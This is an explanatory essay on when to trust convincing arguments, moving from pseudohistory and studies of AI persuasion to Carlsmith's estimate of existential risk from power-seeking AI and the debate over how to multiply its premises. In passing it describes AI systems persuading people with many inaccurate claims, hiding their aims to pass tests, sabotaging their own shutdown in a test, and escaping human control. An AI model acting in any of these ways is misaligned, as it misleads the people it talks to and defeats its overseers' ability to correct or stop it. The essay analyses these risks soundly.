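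When he was young, Alexander read books of pseudohistory. The best one he remembers was Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rearranged the chronology of the ancient world. It seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believhe had been so dumb. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky. This went on for several more rounds.

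Reading other cranks, rather than any argument, changed his mind. Some were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. The story of Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of the fall of Atlantis and also of a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike. Yet each theory had seemed practically proven. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and since he didn't want to spend thirty years learning it properly, he decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

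Psychologists use "learned helplessness" to mean giving up after repeated failure, even when trying again might work. Alexander gave up in this way on judging arguments about the Bronze Age. If someone brings him a brilliant new theory, he will agree that it makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind. Karnofsky also tells people that he sees no problem with their reasoning, but he gives their argument a little weight, while Alexander gives it none.

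### What a convincing argument is worth

Alexander defends this in one parenthesis, as the correct application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then the fact that an argument convinces him is no evidence that it's true. In terms of odds, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of being convinced if the theory is true ÷ chance of being convinced if it is false)

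The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose one in a hundred theories that overturn ancient history is correct, so each starts with odds of 1 to 99. If a reader finds 90% of both the true and the false theories convincing, the likelihood ratio is 1, and finding a theory convincing leaves its odds at 1 to 99. If the reader finds only 60% of the false ones convincing, the ratio is 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 99, and the probability rises from 1% to about 1.5%.

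| Reader | Convinced by true theories | Convinced by false theories | Probability that a convincing theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell them apart | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Slightly better than that | 90% | 60% | 1.5% |
| Well-read amateur | 90% | 9% | 9% |
| Specialist | 90% | 1% | 48% |

The percentages in the table are invented, but they show that all four readers can apply the same rule to the same book and reach very different beliefs. So when people disagree about whether to "follow the argument", they are usually disagreeing about how well a particular person can tell good arguments from bad ones in a particular field.

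Alexander also found a simple way to measure this in himself. Four incompatible theories convinced him, and at most one of them can be true, so he believed every false one he read. Anyone can run the same test on an unfamiliar subject by reading the best case for several views that can't all be right. If each one convinces them as they read it, they should stop judging the views by how convincing the arguments seem.

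Alexander says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the Bronze Age theorist is right, but the arithmetic doesn't support this, because a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability at 1%. If a theory warned of a disaster, 1% might be high enough to matter. The same rule applies to rebuttals. Someone who dismisses the case for AI risk because convincing arguments aren't evidence in that field shouldn't be reassured by a clever essay against it.

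### How well people tell true from false

Alexander's evidence that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones was a few books. There is now much better evidence about the general public, because AI systems can argue with thousands of people under controlled conditions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims using another AI system, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

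The models were most persuasive when instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence. This shifted people's views by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and other methods from the psychology of persuasion all did worse. But the instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence also made the strongest persuaders less accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

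Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) would be inaccurate. The average across everything they tested was between five and six claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

The falsehoods don't seem to be what makes the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy dropped a little further and it persuaded people no better. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly, but listeners still end up with false beliefs.

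The models in that study date from early 2025 or before. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compares newer models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 listeners. The persuaders included the winners of a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people, professional canvassers who had typically held some 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and got about eight hours of paid preparation. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the results in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something neutral.

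| Human persuaders | How far they moved listeners | How much further AI moved them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI lost its advantage and only tied with the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent a minute and a half apart, which roughly matched the debaters' output. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the conditions of the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

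Listeners could barely tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the other side had lied or made things up, and listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. In the last experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the charity.

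This strongly supports Alexander's premise, at least for factual claims in a quick text exchange, but it supports his conclusion less strongly. The researchers checked individual claims, and most of the policies under discussion aren't true or false the way a date for the Exodus is. The listeners were also strangers earning about £12 an hour, with little reason to look anything up. Somebody deciding whether to change careers can take a month and ask people who disagree.

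When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the listeners in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Most people had drifted back to roughly their original views by forgetting, whereas Alexander keeps his on principle when he can't refute an argument.

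This should worry anyone who has finished a long, well-documented argument feeling that it must be right. Adding material makes an argument feel stronger, even when the material consists of extra steps that could each be wrong.

### Who needs the defence, and what it costs

Alexander trusts his own reason in most cases and reserves helplessness for "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about." He thinks people with less education need the defence much more widely, because politicians, crooked salesmen and charming partners could otherwise talk them into anything. So they refuse to be convinced of anything that sounds weird, and he thinks they are right to. He says that acting on whatever ideas seem convincing is the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time, or at least the last skill they should learn, though he made up those figures to express an attitude.

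His best example is doctors. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore exciting new medical studies, then complain almost immediately that between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong. If it's 90%, a doctor who changed treatments after every exciting study would be wrong nine times for each time they were right. The medical profession has instead learned not to believe anything until it has survived many rounds of trials, and has built institutions that sift the trials and tell doctors what to conclude. Individual doctors can be stubborn because these institutions check the evidence for them.

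Alexander's speculation about terrorists is shakier. He recalled a study which found that terrorists were disproportionately well-off and well educated, and that many were engineers. He suggested that a clever engineer may never have had a bad experience with an argument above his level, and so would have no habit of refusing when someone offers him a good argument for terrorism. This could be true, but there are other explanations for the number of engineers, one of which Alexander mentions himself.

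An obvious problem with this defence is that it protects whatever a person already believes. Alexander points out that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird to someone who grew up in certain circles. Deferring to respectable authorities doesn't always help. A law student researching the history of eugenics commented on Slate Star Codex that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic who gave no reasons. The student couldn't say whether religion, general crankiness or just luck had saved Butler from making the same mistake.

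The experts and their arguments for eugenics were wrong, and Butler, who would not change his mind, was right. A eugenicist would have been just as stubborn, but Butler's refusal differs because he was declining to harm people. Karnofsky also wanted the case for acting to be most robust when the action would cause harm.

Alexander concedes that people without the defence are more likely to end up as terrorists or followers of Velikovsky. He is still glad they exist, because they are the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong and make enough noise that normal people start to consider it. It is probably good for a society to have a few such people, but it is much less clear that an individual should want to be one.

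### When people act on the argument

Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, looks at what can happen to people who drop the defence. The rationalists are a community that formed around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on how to think better, and that overlaps heavily with effective altruism. Brennan, who belongs to the community, interviewed ten people with ties to groups in or near it that had gone badly wrong.

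The most notorious is a loose group nicknamed the Zizians, whom Brennan links to six violent deaths. Brennan believes that members acted on an obscure version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, under which they should always escalate when threatened. They had argued for it seriously and coherently for years before the violence began. One man, accused of murdering the main witness in a criminal case against several members, seems to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading her blog. These are accusations, and Brennan calls any account of the group's inner workings speculative because there are no former members to ask.

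Another group, Leverage Research, shows how far wrong a theory of the mind can go when nobody checks it against anything. The group set out to build a complete theory of psychology and tried it out on its own staff. Some of them began using "demons" as a metaphor for mental habits that pass from one person to another. Over time many came to take the occult literally, and the organisation broke into factions that fought each other with rituals. Teams whose work had an outside test, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed more or less normal.

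Many academics treat the beliefs of such groups as cover for isolation, lack of sleep and manipulation. Most of the people Brennan interviewed insisted the beliefs were the main problem. They may be right, but it may also be easier to say that an idea misled you than that a person did. Ten interviews about groups that failed also can't show how often acting on strange conclusions ends badly. Brennan credits the same habit of taking ideas seriously with the rationalists' early, correct views on COVID and early warnings about AI. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting.

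The essay quotes Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both groups. She thought that some people stop trusting ordinary experts, turn out not to be smart enough to reach good conclusions alone, and so end up deferring to others, "but not to the typical authorities." Brennan sees a mild form of this among effective altruists, who often defer to more experienced effective altruists. Friends who all got a belief from the same person can easily seem like independent sources.

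Brennan advises readers to believe a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting people is fine or that one thing is so important that nothing else matters. The case for AI risk can be made in a way that reaches the second conclusion, but it can also be made as the claim that a new technology may be very dangerous, which implies neither. Brennan thinks the people who made that claim early deserve credit.

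### When the habit spreads

Other critics worry about people who rely too heavily on this defence. Helplessness is the right response to knowing very little about a field, they say, but it can become a general attitude to anything hard. People don't usually doubt their ability to drive a car, but a researcher working on AI safety may never finish a thought, because at each step they stop to ask what probability is left after multiplying together all their assumptions, and why they should believe this one when some very smart person doesn't.

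On this view, someone who has built a detailed causal model of a problem can often see directly that part of the model works. Another expert's disagreement alone should then hardly move them, although the expert's reasons might. That confidence can look just like self-deception to an outsider, who sees only two people with similar credentials contradicting each other.

The worry is reasonable, but a researcher can spend years on an idea without believing it. Feeling that one can directly see that a model works is also weak evidence on its own, because Alexander felt the same way about Velikovsky.

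In a conversation with Wiblin and colleagues about Alexander's idea, Carlsmith agreed that the problem was real and said he had seen people agree with one confident speaker after another. He thought it reasonable for such people to stop acting on arguments they can't refute, because otherwise the first smart person they meet will control what they believe. But he also thought that falling back on common sense or experts isn't safe, since experts are sometimes wrong.

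His own method is to keep track of which questions he has studied enough for his opinion to count as evidence. For years he saw the simulation argument as something interesting to learn more about. People he respected took it seriously, but it felt slippery, and he assumed there were objections he hadn't heard. Then he read the literature and wrote a paper on it. He still doesn't know what follows from the argument, but he thinks he would have found any obvious flaw by now, though he doesn't think other people should necessarily trust him about that. He wrote his long report on AI risk partly for the same reason. He was surrounded by smart people with wild ideas and wanted to learn something by investigating the question himself.

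Carlsmith is moving himself down the rows of the table above. That takes months per question, so a person can do it for only a few questions in a lifetime and needs another policy for the rest.

### Whom to believe about AI

AI risk has some features of a field where a layperson should defer to experts. The arguments are long and abstract, the people making them are unusually articulate, and good writers on opposite sides can each persuade the same reader. But AI risk lacks the kind of expert consensus that Alexander could rely on when he gave up judging arguments about ancient history himself. Archaeologists agreed about Velikovsky, and they had spent their careers on excavations that could have proved them wrong.

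Nobody is both expert on AI takeover and impartial about it. Researchers who build AI systems know how the systems behave, but most of them haven't studied how one might escape human control. Most of the people who have studied this chose the subject because the argument had already convinced them, much as most experts on the Book of Revelation are Christians. Staff at the leading companies see the newest systems first, but they have a large financial stake in the answer.

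A layperson can still defer to the full range of expert opinion. Suppose you trust two camps of experts equally, and one puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the other at 0.1%. The plain average is about 5%. Averaging the odds geometrically gives a result closer to the low estimate, about 1%. The two results differ by a factor of five, and there's no agreed way to choose between the methods. But both are well above the near-zero probability that deference gives Velikovsky's claims. So a person who refuses to be argued into a belief about AI still has reason to worry about it, as long as a good share of the experts are worried.

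Some parts of the question are also easier for a non-expert to judge than others. A newspaper reader can judge fairly well whether companies are trying to build systems that act on their own, or whether a model has sabotaged its own shutdown in a test. But they have almost no way to judge whether a much more capable system would keep the habits it learned in training when it faces situations it wasn't trained for. It makes sense to use one's own judgment on the first kind of question and rely on the range of expert opinion for the second, giving extra weight to anything on which people with opposite interests agree.

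That is enough for voting or donating. Someone who plans to work on AI risk for forty years, or to turn down that career because the idea sounds weird, has good reason to spend months examining the argument, as Carlsmith did.

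## What happens when the AI risk argument is broken into steps?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) mostly discusses the reasons for and against each part of the argument, then turns the argument into a calculation. He states it as six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that plan with a good understanding of what power could do for them: 65%.
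2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems people deploy will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

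The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. The first number came from forecasts of AI progress that the report doesn't discuss, and Carlsmith invited readers to use their own. Someone who is certain that such systems will exist by 2070 can divide by 0.65, which raises the total to 7.9%.

The third and fifth premises lower the overall probability most. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any conditions, but developers only need it to behave in the conditions it will meet. They can train hard against any power-seeking they see, limit what the system can do, and test it. A system that hid its aims would pass the tests, but it would have to care about the long term, gain enough from being deployed, and avoid getting caught.

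On the fifth premise, he noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. A disaster on that scale would be far smaller than an existential catastrophe, and it might frighten governments into acting, as nuclear accidents have.

Carlsmith asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and his low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also thought he should probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. A version less than half as long as the original report appeared in the Oxford collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). In it he compares advanced AI to a second advanced species that people are spending heavily to create, without understanding it or knowing whether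 they can control it.

### What the reviewers made of it

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review the draft and give their own probabilities. The reviewers included Tarsney, Lifland, David Thorstad (a philosopher critical of longtermism), and Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both later worked at OpenAI. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's research, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions. The table gives the superforecasters' medians from May 2023. The last column is the overall probability each reviewer stated, which isn't always the product of the other columns.

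| Reviewer | Possible | Incentives | Alignment harder | $1 trillion damage | Humans lose power | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
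| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Kokotajlo's overall estimate is about three million times Thorstad's, although both had read the same report and nearly agreed on the first and last premises.

It takes very little to move the total. Suppose you keep four of Carlsmith's numbers and change only the third and fifth. With Kokotajlo's 75% and 95%, you get

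0.65 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.23

Another reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, put the third premise at 15%. Combining that with Aschenbrenner's 20% for the fifth gives an overall probability of just under 1%. Using Thorstad's figures for the same two premises gives about one in 620,000.

The estimates for each premise are more informative than the totals. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did (42% versus 21%), but their combined probability for the last three was about fifty times lower than his (0.5% versus 25%). So they mainly doubted that people would fail to stop dangerous systems once companies had built them.

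Carlsmith didn't move far toward the forecasters' estimates. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much weight a good record on short-range questions should carry for forecasts about 2070. He also thought the last premise was partly a question of ethics, so he saw less reason to defer to them on it. That is reasonable, but without that premise their medians are still about 0.5% for humanity's permanent loss of power, compared with his 5.4%.

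In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said he thought the report's total was much too low and gave 77% instead. He disagreed partly about warning shots, meaning AI disasters bad enough to frighten people but not to wipe them out. Soares expected few of these, because he thought a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone, or nearly so. He also expected people to fail to act on any warning they got. His example was COVID, a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, after which he still saw no prospect of a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

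Carlsmith found the COVID example fairly compelling, but noted that the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked strong reactions. If an AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares granted that this might be enough, but didn't expect a disaster to fall within such a narrow range.

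### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also objected that dividing the argument into steps and multiplying their probabilities would have produced a low number almost regardless of the facts.

This objection goes back to the 2016 US election. In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to become the Republican nominee for president. He put each at 50% and gave Trump about a 2% chance, since 0.5⁶ is 1.6%. Trump then got through the first four. By Silver's estimates, Trump had a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky used the case to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them into a number that is far too small.

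He blamed three mistakes. The first is that people don't properly imagine the earlier stages having happened. A made-up model of the Trump forecast shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Trump is a strong candidate who gets through each stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that he is a weak one who gets through each stage 40% of the time. Looked at from the start, every stage seems to be a coin flip:

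0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

But his chance of getting through all six is

0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.11

which is seven times what six separate coin flips would give. Four wins would also be strong evidence that he is the strong kind of candidate, and his chance of getting through the last two would then be about 72%, close to what the markets said. Silver's error, if he made one, was to picture a Trump who had won four times and was still the Trump of August 2015.

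People also avoid assigning high probabilities, especially if they have read a lot about overconfidence. The markets' 74% chance of Trump winning the nomination implied something like a 90% chance that he would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. Those numbers would have sounded reckless without the markets. Someone who never gives any step more than 80% can't give a six-step argument more than about 26%, however good the argument is.

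The third mistake is to overlook ways the outcome could happen without every stage. Yudkowsky didn't think this mistake had mattered much in Silver's case. He added that people who want an outcome to look unlikely will be tempted to keep adding stages.

His other target was Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate had far more steps than Hanson's. Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) and in a note added to the repost of Yudkowsky's essay. He said he had conditioned every step on the earlier ones, and had left out other routes because none that people suggested seemed nearly as likely. He wanted to see how well the method had performed before anybody called it a fallacy. A reader who had worked on Tetlock's Good Judgment Project recalled that the best forecasters there used the method all the time.

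Kaufman was right about the name. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct by definition, so a wrong total has to come from wrong inputs or from the claim that every step is needed. One surprising election also doesn't refute a forecast of 2%. But the advice to "condition on the earlier steps" is hard to follow. To assign a probability to Carlsmith's fifth premise, you have to picture a world in which companies have built very capable systems, alignment has proved hard, people have deployed the systems anyway, and the damage has passed $1 trillion. You then have to judge what sort of civilisation would let all that happen, and how well it would handle what comes next.

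### Did it happen to Carlsmith?

According to Soares, someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps give 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith had presented the argument in both three-step and six-step versions, and his 5% estimate lies between those two figures. Soares worried that the estimate reflected little besides the argument's format.

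That coincidence is weak evidence, because Carlsmith's six probabilities ranged from 40% to 95%, while six equal steps would each have to be about 61% to give the same result. His three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, also came to about 5%. That agreement isn't conclusive, though, since he had tried to make the versions match and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six steps.

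Soares provided better evidence by testing himself. He put the three steps at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%. He then wrote down quick numbers for the six-step version:

0.85 × 1.00 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 1.00 ≈ 0.69

So the fallacy lowered the estimate of a reviewer who was complaining about it by eight points. Other reviews show the same pattern. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Some of this has other explanations. Kokotajlo may have been counting routes outside the premises, and multiplying a group's medians doesn't generally give the group's median total. Still, all the gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky predicted, and the superforecasters' overall estimate is five times the product of their medians.

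Other people have reached totals close to Carlsmith's. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had assigned probabilities to the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later thought should be more like 4%. This agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because using the same six premises pushes everyone towards a few per cent.

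Carlsmith defended his approach by saying that some arguments contain more separate conditions than others. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities, and the tiny result is correct. The skill lies in identifying which conditions are separate. He thought the AI case had at least three, because a sensible person could separately doubt that advanced AI will arrive, that aligning it is hard, and that people will fail and die. If a deeper fact connects several steps, it should be a step itself. Silver, for example, should have included a step for whether Trump was a good campaigner.

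He accepted that his fourth and fifth premises might be more closely connected than he had allowed, and was already thinking of revising the fifth. But he couldn't see why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives. The best link he could find between such different steps was that Yudkowsky might be right about things in general. That link is fair, because if four of a person's surprising predictions come true, you should give the fifth more credence.

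### The opposite warning

Karnofsky, by contrast, worried that people forget conditions and overrate steps, which would make the total probability too high. He and Yudkowsky can both be right, because they had different kinds of claim in mind.

If the outcome could still happen when one of the steps fails, the total may be too low. If every step could hold without the outcome happening, a condition is missing and the total may be too high.

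In Carlsmith's argument, a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. A company might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or a scientist might build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith called his estimate a lower bound for this reason, but he didn't think such cases made up most of the danger. If all the premises are true, however, a catastrophe must follow, because the last two describe the catastrophe itself. The chain therefore can't be missing a step in the way that Hanson's could. It can only have steps rated too high, most likely the fifth, where one number covers many conditions. Ben Levinstein, another reviewer, wanted the discussion of that premise to pay more attention to whether AI systems on our side could hold off those that aren't. Someone who had never considered this might well rate the premise too high.

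The value of a donation is another matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a research grant produces a useful safety technique, a 50% chance that the leading companies then use it, a 20% chance that nobody else would have found it in time, and a 10% chance that it turns a disaster into a survivable accident. The grant then removes

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002

of the risk, or 0.2%. If the risk is 5%, that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and an honest critic could easily add another condition, such as the technique still working on the next generation of systems. Perhaps the grant could help in some way nobody has listed, but it could also do harm in ways nobody has listed.

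Yudkowsky's warning matters most for the claim that AI might cause a catastrophe, and Karnofsky's for the claim that a particular plan will help prevent one. A person can underestimate the danger while overestimating how much their own donation reduces it. This is probably common among donors who were drawn to the subject by the size of the stakes.

### Many roads to one disaster

If AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, it may be a mistake to write the argument as a single chain. Kaj Sotala made this reply most fully in a 2018 book chapter, "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk". He listed alternatives at each point where earlier writers had tended to describe only one possibility. For example, an AI system might escape human control, but its owners might also release it to make money or keep up with a rival, or keep it nominally confined while following all its advice.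 It also might not need to be far more intelligent than people if it were good enough at one dangerous thing. Someone who refutes the escape scenario has therefore ruled out only part of the risk.

Lists of routes can mislead as badly as lists of steps. Suppose a writer names ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, and a cautious reader gives each one 10%, because anything lower feels dismissive. The chance of at least one is

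1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If the right figure for each was 1%, the answer should have been under 10%. This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and it comes from the same reluctance to assign extreme probabilities. Sotala's routes also depend on one another, as the three from 80,000 Hours do.

Soares used a different version of the reply. He complained that Carlsmith had made catastrophe depend on everything going wrong, when it might be survival that depends on everything going right. He offered an example, stressing that the numbers weren't his own. For humanity to survive to 2070, perhaps we need at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%). The chance of having all three is

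0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.225

which leaves a 77.5% chance of disaster. He made the same case at greater length in a 2022 essay, in which the state of the world, the technology and the organisation that builds it all have to be good enough at once.

Now suppose that any one of those three things is enough to save us. Disaster then requires all three to be missing, and the chance of that is

0.50 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.05

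The same three guesses give a 77.5% chance of disaster if survival requires all three conditions to hold, and a 5% chance if any one of them is enough. By coincidence, these are almost exactly the totals Soares and Carlsmith reached, respectively.

Neither extreme is believable. Carlsmith replied that some worlds lacking at least one of the three would surely survive, since a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If 40% of those worlds survived, total survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4, or about 54%. Soares's version therefore depends most on a number he left out, the chance of surviving without all three. He thinks this chance is close to zero because he expects a misaligned system to have both the ability and a reason to kill everyone. That may be so, but it needs a separate argument beyond rearranging the steps.

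Safety measures raise a similar question. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne treated the things that might save humanity as layers of protection, all of which must fail for disaster to occur. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, replied that for someone who has no idea how well each layer works, the chance of destruction is higher than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to one another. If four independent layers each fail half the time, all four fail together only about 6% of the time. But if one cause, such as a race between companies, weakens all four, adding a fifth may not help much.

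### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares went further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Yudkowsky has long illustrated this with chess. An amateur facing a far stronger player can't predict the opponent's moves, since anyone who could would play just as well, but everybody can predict that the amateur will lose. On this view, asking for a detailed story of how AI would defeat humanity and then multiplying the probabilities of its details makes a safe prediction look far-fetched.

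If a sceptic says that the story about engineered viruses is unlikely, and so is the one about hacked power stations, it is fair to reply that a capable opponent would pick whatever works. But Carlsmith didn't make the mistake of judging each story separately, because his fifth premise covers every way humans might lose power without specifying any of them.

The comparison with chess also assumes much of what is in dispute. The amateur is already playing a stronger opponent who wants to win, and can't shut the opponent down, call in other strong players or stop the game. The comparison supports a high probability for Carlsmith's fifth premise once a powerful system is working against us, but it isn't evidence about how likely the third is. We also have millions of games showing that strong players beat weak ones, and no similar record for AI takeovers. Many past thinkers were sure where history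 would end up but vague about how it would get there.

People who read the book still tend to turn its argument back into a chain of steps, and it's hard to see what else they could do if they find some of its claims more convincing than others. In a review, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog combined his own probabilities to estimate the chance of extinction. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praised the review as substantive and in good faith in a long reply.

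### Spreading out the uncertainty

Carlsmith calculated his total from a single number for each step, although he was very unsure of most of them. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay posted under the name Froolow, Alex Bates used a range for each step instead. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, the longtermist foundation that Bankman-Fried financed. His best estimate of the risk was 1.6%, and he concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

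A case with two steps shows where such results come from. Suppose each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, you have no idea which, and the two are unrelated. Your best guess for each step is 50%, and there are four equally likely worlds:

| First step | Second step | Chance that both happen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The average of the last column is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%, so spreading out the uncertainty hasn't changed the mean. But in three worlds out of four the risk is 9% or less, so the risk in a typical world is much lower than the average. With six steps and wider ranges, this gap can be far larger.

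As with Alice's investment, the mean is the figure to act on, because although the typical world is safe, you don't know whether you are in a typical one.

Bates got 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds across the possible worlds, which favours low estimates more than a plain average does, as it did with the two camps of experts. In the table above, this method gives about 13%, roughly half the true mean. The gap grows when one view is extreme. If nine people put a risk at 10% and a tenth gives Thorstad's one in five million, the plain average is 9% and the geometric one is about 3%. There are arguments for combining experts' estimates this way, but the method is much harder to justify for averaging over worlds you might be in.

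The probabilities of the two steps may also be related. If they are always both 10% or both 90%, only the first and last rows of the table are possible, and the mean rises to 41%. An analyst whose simulation draws each probability separately will leave out this relationship, however carefully they choose the ranges, and so make the first mistake Yudkowsky describes.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum also complained that all of Bates's simulated worlds contained the same chain of steps. They thought allowing for other chains would probably raise the estimated risk. Bates agreed that the chance that people invent AI and something terrible happens as a result was substantially higher than 1.6%, and said the contest had asked about a narrower scenario.

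Bates's practical advice still holds. He wanted funders to spend considerably more on finding out whether we live in the bad world and less on refining the average risk estimate. In the two-step example, 81% of the total risk comes from the one bad world in four. Finding out whether we live in that world would be very valuable because the right response there is very different from the right response in the others. People who think the average is 10% have just as much reason to agree with him.

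### Should anyone trust the total?

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against relying on such numbers in government. It says a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who want to restrict the open release of AI models have to explain to the companies and users who would lose out why they should make that sacrifice, and a speculative probability doesn't explain much. The essay doesn't object to researchers making forecasts or to private decision-makers using them.

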